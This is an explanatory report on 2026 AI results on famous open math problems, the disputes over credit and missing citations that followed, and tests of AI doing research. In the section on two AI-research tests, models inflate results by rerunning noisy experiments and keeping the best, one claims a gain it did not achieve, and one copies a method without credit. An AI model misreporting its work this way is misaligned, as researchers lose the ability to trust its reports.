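The case that models succeed mainly on neglected problems is much weaker now. Experts had worked on the unit distance problem for decades, and Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the disproof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, without hesitation. The October release includes results on 90 of what Leech and colleagues describe as the top 500 open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI. If all 500 were among the 4,000, the model got results on 18% of them and only 8% of the others. A model that succeeded mainly on neglected problems would show the opposite pattern. However, OpenAI may have spent more computing on the famous problems, and both figures include partial results.

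The best reply to the charge that companies picked easy problems is a list that mathematicians drew up in 2000, long before any language model. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose its seven Millennium Prize Problems for their importance and difficulty, and six were still open at the start of 2026. AI has since solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations, and Alpöge and Claude have solved another, the Riemann hypothesis.

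The Navier–Stokes and Riemann results took unusual effort. TechSpot reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for Navier–Stokes, and the Riemann proof took an expert six weeks. These successes show that models can contribute to the hardest problems, but how often they solve ordinary problems on an ordinary budget is still an open question. In May, a second Google DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%, at a few hundred dollars per problem. The agent tried only problems that someone had already translated into formal logic.

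Even among hard problems, success may also depend on how well a problem suits models. Once a problem is solved, it is easy to see that the necessary tools were already in the literature, as with the number fields in the unit distance proof, but nobody could have listed beforehand which of the 4,000 problems would be solved. Mathematicians would learn much more about what suits a model from an accurate list of predictions published in advance than they can from the successes.

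### When a low success rate is good enough

A low success rate can still be good value if attempts are cheap. Leech and colleagues roughly estimate that each successful attempt in October cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, the whole run cost $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,100 to $10,800 for each of the 372 results and $1,700 to $17,000 for each full solution. Failed attempts may have cost more, because a model that finds no proof tends to use up its whole budget, but even $17,000 is far below a mathematician's annual salary.

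For someone who needs one particular theorem rather than any 372, a 9.3% success rate means the first attempt will probably fail. The rate alone doesn't show whether more attempts would help. If every problem had a 9.3% chance on every run and the runs were independent, ten runs would solve about 62% of the problems, by the same formula as in the one-in-a-million example. If the model always solved the same 9.3%, ten runs would still solve 9.3%. The truth is presumably somewhere in between. In the random sample of conjectures, a second and a third attempt each resolved about a fifth of the remaining conjectures, but those attempts used different models and could build on the earlier work.

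Checking answers often takes more work than generating them. Google DeepMind's mathematicians had to examine 212 answers to find five new results, or about 42 per result. If each answer had taken two hours on average, they would have spent about 85 hours per new result, mostly on wrong answers.

If Aletheia had written its proofs in Lean, the proof assistant would have rejected the 137 wrong answers and accepted the 63 correct ones. But 50 of those answered the wrong question and eight were already known, so specialists would still have had to read all 63, and search the literature for each, to find the five new ones.

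## Earlier human work behind the results and disputes over credit

Searching for earlier solutions also helps decide who deserves credit. A language model's result can depend on other people's work in at least four ways. The model may retrieve a published answer, combine published ideas into something new, repeat a published argument without citing it, or draw on work not yet published. Retrieval adds no new theorem to mathematics. In the other cases the theorem can be new and correct, but people can still disagree about whose ideas it contains.

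### Ten Erdős problems that people had already solved

In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke reported that GPT-5 had identified 10 Erdős problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on 11 more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Thomas Bloom, whose website lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had not known about, according to The Decoder.

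Weil deleted the post. Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash* reports that other OpenAI researchers deleted or revised theirs and acknowledged that the model had located existing papers. Olson (2025) wrote in the Bloomberg column *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had taken answers from the internet and presented them as its own. That seems to blame the wrong party, since by Bloom's account GPT-5 returned references and it was Weil who claimed the problems were previously unsolved.

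The references were still useful. Erdős wrote more than 1,000 papers, and solutions to his problems may be in articles on other subjects. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems on Bloom's site changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, some of them because someone had rediscovered an old proof. At that rate, the site's users would take nearly two months to mark ten problems as solved.

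Two months later, on Christmas morning, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of Erdős problem 333 that he and Liam Price had obtained from a language model. They mistakenly believed it was the first Erdős problem that a model had solved by itself before any person had. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto said he had now made this mistake twice and asked the site's users to search the literature more carefully.

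### The existence of Yang–Mills theory

In 1954 Chen-Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a type of theory that turned out to describe every fundamental force except gravity. Physicists use it with well-tested approximations and simulations. But as 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) explains, nobody had proved that the exact quantum theory makes mathematical sense.

One way to define the theory is as an average over all possible fields *A*, in which each field has a weight that depends on a quantity *S*(*A*) called its action. The average value of some measurement *O* is then

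$$\langle O\rangle=\frac1Z\int O(A)\,e^{-S(A)}\,dA,$$

where *Z* makes the weights add up to 1. A field has a value at every point of space and time, so this integral has infinitely many variables and no ready-made meaning. A common approach is to replace space and time with a finite grid, where the integral is an ordinary one. Mathematicians then have to prove that the averages settle down as the grid becomes finer and larger, and that the result obeys the axioms of a quantum field theory.

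This research programme, constructive quantum field theory, had succeeded for simpler theories. In the 1980s Tadeusz Bałaban proved important estimates for the grid version of Yang–Mills theory in four dimensions, but did not complete the construction. Few people continued the work. According to 4 gravitons, most physicists and mathematicians did not know enough about each other's field, and the problem looked too hard to build a career on.

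On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, which describes force-carrying particles without matter, exists in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, proving that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero (a "mass gap"), is still open.

OpenAI did not publish the proof at first. It approached David Gross, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, who formed a committee with Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Jaffe helped found constructive field theory and, with Witten, wrote *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, the official description of the prize problem.

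A month later the committee reported on its check of OpenAI's first submission. According to Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, the main difficulty was establishing whether the submission proved the theorem OpenAI had announced. The formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. Satisfying the axioms does not show this, since a theory of particles that never interact also satisfies them. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

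The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. The committee's statement does not name that work, so readers cannot judge from it how much of the construction is new. The criticism is credible because OpenAI itself had chosen Gross, presumably hoping for approval. It also makes the Yang–Mills proof an example of both recombination and missing credit.

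Many people objected to the committee's decision to withhold the proof while checking it. On 25 November the committee released the rest of OpenAI's material without assessing it, and said it would not delay any more releases before physicists had discussed what the policy should be.

OpenAI has said little about how it obtained the proof. Ethan Sussman and Levent Alpöge had also been working on the problem with AI. According to OpenAI's timeline, it had the result before the two posted their unfinished work, but their attempt shows that others also thought the problem was within reach.

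### A proof that starts where an earlier paper stopped

One of OpenAI's ten August results shows recombination more clearly because the earlier work's author has described the connection. It concerns games where two separated players share entangled quantum particles and answer a referee's questions. Suppose they can win a game at most 90% of the time. If they play 100 independent rounds, they win them all with probability at most $0.9^{100}$, or about one in 38,000. If they receive all 100 questions at once, each answer can depend on all the questions that player has received, and it is much harder to prove that their chance of winning every round falls this quickly as the number of rounds grows.

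Henry Yuen proved in 2016 that the chance falls at least polynomially with the number of rounds *n*, for example in proportion to 1/*n*. OpenAI's model proved that it falls exponentially. Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the new proof "starts from where my paper left off". He says it gets past the limits of his 2016 strategy by using techniques that specialists in two other fields probably know "in some collective fashion". If so, the techniques already existed, though perhaps no single person knew them all.

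Yuen had tried the problem with GPT-5.5 about a month earlier and made little progress. Almost the same literature was available for both attempts, so access to the literature was not enough. OpenAI's stronger model probably made a difference, but the company's prompts and computing budget may have too.

### Complaints about missing citations

Two mathematicians objected that other results in the August release used earlier work without attribution. Vidmar (2026) reports in *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000* that Steven Miller of Yeshiva University recognised an argument from his 2016 paper in the proof about how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge made a similar complaint about the construction of a non-sofic group. A group is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can approximate its multiplication as closely as desired. Mikhail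 Gromov introduced the idea in 1999, and nobody had found a non-sofic group until August.

Vidmar describes these complaints as claims rather than verdicts. Neither complaint implies that a theorem is false. To judge them, a specialist would have to compare the texts and decide whether the new proof follows the old one's distinctive steps or only uses a standard technique. OpenAI does not appear to have published a correction or a detailed reply.

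The model may have learned the argument from Miller's paper or from a later paper that used it, or derived it independently. Which of these happened matters for measuring the model's ability, but it hardly affects whether Miller's paper should be cited. Mathematicians who independently rediscover a published argument are still expected to cite it once they know about it.

The Leiden Declaration warns that models "frequently return outputs that do not properly cite the human works they synthesize", as *Mathematicians warn of AI threats to profession as industry encroaches* reports. But models can also help find such works, as GPT-5 did for the Erdős problems. According to Vidmar, people wrote OpenAI's August papers around the model's arguments. They could have asked a model to look for earlier versions of those arguments and then shown the results to specialists before publication.

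### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The most serious dispute is about work that Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge had not yet published. They had been using AI to extend Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa's work on fluids with an external force. Quanta Magazine reports that Buckmaster announced the pair's results 12 hours before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. He also released a statement questioning how OpenAI had come to work on the problem and describing private talks about credit. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, gave a different account of the talks in TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

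| Question | Buckmaster's account | OpenAI's account | What is established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI start? | News of the pair's work had reached the company | It heard a rumour and later realised that it concerned the pair | It started after the rumour, whose source is unclear |
| Did the model learn from the pair's drafts? | He does not know, but they had put their drafts into Codex | Nobody looked at them, but de-identified usage data may have helped to improve its models | Nothing either way |
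| How much did people contribute? | Much more than OpenAI first told him | "Very little human input" | People directed the agents in several ways |
| Did Bubeck try to remove Alpöge as an author? | Yes, he asked twice | Not from Alpöge's own work | Only the two conflicting accounts |

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the rumour had come from the internet. *A Modest Proposal*, a blog post on Columbia University's mathematics site, reports finding no such rumour online from 1 September, when OpenAI says it started. The post cites another account that traces the rumour to private messages originating at OpenAI.

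OpenAI's own write-up supports Buckmaster on human input. After about 100 agents found a singularity in the Euler equations with no external force, OpenAI moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Its staff also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. Bubeck says nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, but they could still direct the search.

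The most important question is whether the pair's unpublished drafts helped OpenAI's model. Buckmaster found it suspicious that OpenAI had used an external force, since almost nobody else he knew of was trying that route. But the model could have arrived at that route without the drafts. The official statement of the prize problem has versions with and without a force, and OpenAI says it gave all of them to different groups of agents. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had also published their approach, and the agents could search a stored copy of the internet.

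The pair had not solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so their drafts could have supplied a direction or a technique but not the finished proof. OpenAI also says the proofs differ significantly. But some influence is still possible given the dates. Buckmaster says the pair had their Euler result by 15 August, and OpenAI started training its new model on 28 August.

According to TNW, it would help settle the question to know which OpenAI products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on that data, and what the agents' logs contain. An independent auditor could also search the training data for distinctive formulas from the drafts, since de-identification removes names and account details but would probably leave the equations. OpenAI's denial would be much stronger if the search found nothing. If it found the drafts, further tests would be needed to show whether they had influenced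 the result.

The two accounts of the authorship talks may be closer than they look. Both describe an offer for Buckmaster to write a paper presenting OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Bubeck says this was the context for his remark that things would be simpler if Alpöge did not work for Anthropic. When Buckmaster said he would go public, Bubeck asked why he would ruin his career. Buckmaster took this as a threat. Bubeck has apologised for the words but says he was asking why anyone would risk their career over unfounded accusations.

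The contribution of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa is much less controversial. Quanta Magazine says that both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on their work. Córdoba told Scientific American that he and Martínez-Zoroa were "a little bit in shock".

### Who signs the paper

Companies and mathematicians disagree about who can be the author of a proof produced by a language model. OpenAI put only the company's name on the unit distance paper. Anthropic listed Claude as the author of its August paper on the zeta function's zeros. The Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, reserves authorship for people. Silicon Reckoner's *mathematics is not rational really* describes the declaration as something of a consensus among mathematicians.

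Readers can tell from a company's name whom to hold responsible, but not what the model and individual employees did. Listing Claude as an author shows where most of the argument came from, but Claude cannot answer for a missing citation or decide to withdraw the paper. Limiting authorship to people guarantees that someone is responsible, but can make a person who contributed few ideas look like the discoverer. A statement of who did what, like the one from the spanning tree algorithm's three authors, avoids that problem whichever rule is used.

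Silicon Reckoner calls the author a "social convention", and the Navier–Stokes talks show how far authorship can depart from who contributed to a result. OpenAI offered to make Buckmaster the lead author of a rewritten version of a proof he had never seen. In his first message to Alpöge, Bubeck had offered the pair "all the academic accolades" for the result. If they had accepted, the list of authors would probably have left out Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whose ideas may have been essential to the proof.

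US courts have held that only a person can be the author of a copyrighted work, and copyright protects the wording of a proof but not its ideas. Even if a model took its whole argument from Miller's 2016 paper, copyright law would probably not help Miller as long as the wording was different. Mathematicians rely on citation to give credit for ideas, and they enforce it through referees, editors and public complaints.

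Whether someone's work contributed to a result depends on what would have happened without it, not on who owns the result. Bałaban's work could have made the Yang–Mills proof possible without giving him any legal claim to it, and a company can own a paper even if its employees contributed none of the mathematics.

### Why training data makes novelty hard to establish

Developers rarely publish the full text they train their models on, so outsiders usually cannot check whether it includes a particular argument. It may include unpublished drafts that were posted online, which a search limited to journals would miss. TheHigherGeometer quotes a mathematician whose unfinished paper appeared on a public web page in January 2025 without his knowledge. He understands that AI models ingested it about 18 months later. In July 2026 a graduate student sent him 37 pages of AI-written text about how the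 draft related to a seven-page AI paper. His account does not show that the draft influenced that paper, but such influence would be hard to rule out.

Researchers can at least rule out memorised answers by using problems with unpublished solutions, as First Proof did. The physicist Suvrat Raju and a colleague collected such problems from other physicists. Each would take a leading specialist about a day to solve. In September 2026 the best models solved about 60% of the problems, and GPT-6 Astra later solved nearly 90%, according to *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026). This is strong evidence that models can do more than retrieve answers, but it does not show that their methods are new. In the gene-transfer case, for instance, the answer was unpublished but an earlier paper contained the central idea.

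A developer could measure how much one source contributed by training the same model without it and comparing the results, but this would be extremely expensive for a leading model. A cheaper option is to use a model whose training ended before the source appeared. This might work for a draft from August 2026, but not for a paper from 2016, because no language model that old could attempt the problem. Removing an influential paper from the training data also would not remove its ideas, since later papers, lecture notes and textbooks would still contain them.

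## What the results show about general models as against specialised systems

Developers use these results to argue that building more general AI will benefit science. When OpenAI announced the unit distance proof, it reasoned that a model that can keep a long argument coherent and connect distant fields should also be useful in materials science, engineering and medicine. It called these abilities part of its "longer-term path toward more automated research". OpenAI's *Our new blog for science* describes faster discovery as "one of the most impactful ways" to make artificial general intelligence, the company's long-term goal, benefit everyone.

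When Google DeepMind released AI co-scientist to researchers, it wrote that AI can help to "dramatically accelerate the pace of breakthroughs". Anthropic concluded more narrowly from its August work on the zeta function's zeros that models like Claude can extend the reach of mathematicians' ideas. After the Riemann proof, Levent Alpöge went further and called the work "one dawn across science of something far greater" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*).

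This argument works only if the models really are general and their success in mathematics carries over to sciences where answers are harder to check. It also assumes that specialised systems could not deliver the same benefits, and that solved problems are what scientists need.

### Which models produced the proofs

OpenAI's statement that the model behind the unit distance proof was general-purpose doesn't specify how much mathematics was in its training. OpenAI describes the training data of GPT-5.6, a public model, in similarly general terms, as "diverse datasets" that include publicly available information from the internet. The amount of mathematics matters because a model that became good at proofs by practising heavily on problems with checkable answers might need similar problems in other sciences, where they often don't exist.

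The best evidence that general models can work across fields comes from Google. The same generation of Gemini models proposed both sphere arrangements and leukaemia drugs, although people had to build a separate scaffold for each kind of task. No company appears to have published laboratory tests of hypotheses from the models behind the hardest proofs of 2026, so those models have no comparable record.

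Customers could not use most of these models when the results came out.

| Result in 2026 | Model | Public at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance construction, May | Unnamed OpenAI model | No |
| OpenAI's ten problems, August | Internal version of Astra | No |
| 67.2% bound for the zeta function's zeros, August | Research version of Claude | No |
| Navier–Stokes proof, September | Internal OpenAI model | No |
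| OpenAI's October release | Internal OpenAI model | No |
| Aaronson–Ambainis proof, November | Anthropic model | No |
| Riemann proof, November | Unspecified version of Claude | Unclear |
| Grid version of the Standard Model of particle physics, November | GPT-6 Astra | Yes |

In one case, OpenAI's *Science* page credits GPT-6 Astra with helping to turn an idea into a detailed proof. Public models proved new theorems without such help in the second round of First Proof, but the most famous results came from stronger models.

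The delay before release can be short. OpenAI published Astra's ten results at the start of August and said on 1 September that it would soon release the model broadly. However, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company planned to limit Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first. The version scientists can buy may therefore be less general than the one OpenAI tested.

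### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography is the clearest case so far of these abilities having practical consequences. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks its researchers found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other applies to a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use.

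On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. They had already told the government, and both now plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

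The companies did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. There are good security reasons for this, but it prevents outsiders from estimating how much the models contributed. The announcement credits researchers who were testing models but does not describe what the models did.

The cryptography work also leaves open whether success extends to fields without exact checking, because cryptography is still mathematics. If an attack is fast enough to run, anyone can test whether it recovers a secret key. For a slower attack, experts have to check a calculation of how many steps it would take, which is harder but does not require years of experiments.

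Whether such a discovery is a benefit depends on who makes it first. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a reasonable argument for testing existing models but a weaker one for building more capable models, since the same abilities would help attackers who got access to them.

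### Two tests on AI research

Results in AI research are harder to check than proofs. A new training method can be scored numerically, but each measurement is slow and expensive, and repeated runs give different scores.

The research group Epoch AI used this kind of problem to test whether models can innovate (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one, giving each model 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. It compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

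On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after correcting for the method's much slower training and excluding improvements that came from luck. Sol seems to have achieved even that by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, although the model claimed it had.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. Suppose a useless method scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 between runs. The best of ten runs will score about 51.5 on average, so reporting only that run would suggest a gain of 1.5 points. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own out. Repeating a noisy experiment can produce a better score by chance, but Lean would reject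 a false proof however many times a model submitted it.

Newer models did better, probably because their training data included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it, but did not match the original. Claude Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO and stopped after several failed experiments. The models therefore had trouble making the idea work even when they had it.

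*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on whole research projects. The agents received the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote those papers graded the results. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on Claude Opus 4.8, further computing for experiments and full internet access. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

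The agents proposed directions much like those of the human researchers, but then dismissed them on the basis of small or artificial datasets. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, went wrong in almost all the same ways.

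Some of these failures might be easy to fix, since encouragement from a non-mathematician was enough to keep Claude working on the Riemann hypothesis in August. But models probably need more than encouragement to choose convincing data and recognise a weak conclusion.

Both tests are small. Epoch AI compared against one human invention, and Kirgis and colleagues used two papers, whose authors knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. The models tested were also older than those behind the autumn proofs. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were progressing fast, so results from the summer may soon be out of date.

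METR has also found signs that AI is already speeding up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. This is consistent with the failed projects, because agents that can do the engineering save researchers a lot of time even if people still have to choose the questions and judge the answers.

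### From proofs to practical science

Williams raises the possibility that the intelligence needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. Models might then solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. The opposite view, that the ability transfers to other fields, is just as uncomfortable for developers. Williams quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, as calling the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Anyone who takes the proof as a sign that general models will soon transform medicine also has to take that warning seriously, since both predictions depend on this transfer.

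Even if better reasoning does transfer, it cannot replace experiments. Suppose developing a drug takes ten years, one of which goes into deciding what to test. A model that made the decision in a day would shorten the work by only about 10%. It could help much more by choosing better candidates. If one drug in ten succeeds and better choices raise that to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many treatments. The laboratory results from AI co-scientist and Robin cannot show such an improvement, because no candidate has gone through trials as a result of their proposals.

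In a January paper on AI as a scientific collaborator, OpenAI (2026) also argued that models can help scientists without making discoveries, by relieving bottlenecks such as reading large literatures, writing code and checking calculations. The engineering work in the study by Kirgis and colleagues supports this. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to compare the time saved with the time spent correcting mistakes, and famous proofs provide little evidence for that comparison.

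### Where specialised systems lead

AlphaProof is a specialised system that Google DeepMind trained by reinforcement learning, starting from a language model, to write proofs in Lean. In July 2024, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, taking up to three days on some. A separate geometry system solved a fourth, and together the two systems reached silver-medal standard.

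In the research on Kakeya sets, Deep Think, which is based on a general-purpose model, found a proof, and AlphaProof only translated it into Lean. General models have since taken over much of the formalisation too. OpenAI used one model both to solve its ten August problems and to formalise the solutions.

A general model has an advantage on research problems because mathematicians write most of their work in prose, and a system that works only in Lean would have much less material to draw on. A specialised system might still have solved the same problems, but nobody appears to have tried one on them. Researchers could test this by giving AlphaProof the roughly 250 theorems from OpenAI's October release that have matching Lean statements, with the same computing budget as OpenAI's model.

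Specialised models are clearly ahead of general language models in weather forecasting. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, was trained on about four decades of weather records. It uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict conditions six hours ahead, and repeats this step to produce a ten-day forecast. It was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures. A language model can explain how storms form, but text about the weather is a poor substitute for decades of measurements. AlphaFold has a similar advantage in predicting the shapes of proteins.

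Specialised systems do not always keep their lead. In matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve did at least as well as the specialised AlphaTensor. Temperature forecasting is probably different because it requires data about current temperatures, whereas a model can improve a search program using its knowledge of code and mathematics.

The two kinds of system also work together. When AI co-scientist uses AlphaFold, some of the credit for a good hypothesis may belong to AlphaFold. Google could measure AlphaFold's contribution by running the same questions without it. Such combinations weaken the case that science needs ever more general models, because a modest general model with good specialised tools might be enough for many tasks.

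Specialised systems also usually bring fewer risks. GraphCast, which forecasts weather, cannot help anyone attack a cipher. For the more general AI co-scientist, Google DeepMind commissioned independent tests of whether people could misuse it for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear purposes, and then added software to flag unethical research goals. A specialised model of viruses or toxins could also be dangerous, but its developers would have far fewer uses to examine.

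### Solving problems and understanding mathematics

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to how AI companies use famous problems as benchmarks. In their declaration, published by Tao (2026) as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can now solve major problems but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of understanding.

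Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy for progress because it required new ideas, which others then simplified, taught and used elsewhere. If a model produces a proof that nobody studies, the problem is solved without these benefits. The medallists warn that mass-producing true-or-false answers could "destroy fertile ground". They add that mathematicians often give students problems mainly to develop the students' skills.

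More than 7,000 people had signed the declaration within a week. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the objections "will not age well". Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding changes. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb.

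The comparison is only partly convincing. The mathematicians who wrote the classification each understood the parts they had written, whereas Alpöge relied on Claude for much of the technical work on the Riemann proof, and when he released it, other mathematicians had only the Lean code. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told Golden (2026), in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, that the proof was very likely to be right because it had passed the computer's check. Asked in effect whether that amounted to understanding it, he said "Not yet" and that he would have to do the work.

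OpenAI has partly accepted the medallists' point. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which OpenAI published on 26 October, describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". OpenAI asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of the new results and to advise on how to release them. If the manuscripts are raw data, the number of solved problems is a poor measure of the benefit to mathematics, and much of the remaining work falls to people outside OpenAI.

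The unit distance proof shows that this work can be useful. Thomas Bloom asked whether it had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem and gave "a moderated yes", because number theory turned out to be much more useful in discrete geometry than people had suspected. By August, OpenAI had listed five papers that built on the result, including one in which Bloom, Will Sawin and two colleagues disproved the sum-product conjecture for real numbers.

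Neither Nguyen's reply nor OpenAI's new release process addresses the medallists' concern about students. In November, OpenAI expanded its offer of free access to its best models to 200,000 researchers. That will help many of them use AI in their work, but it also makes it easier for students to skip the problems that would have taught them to do research.
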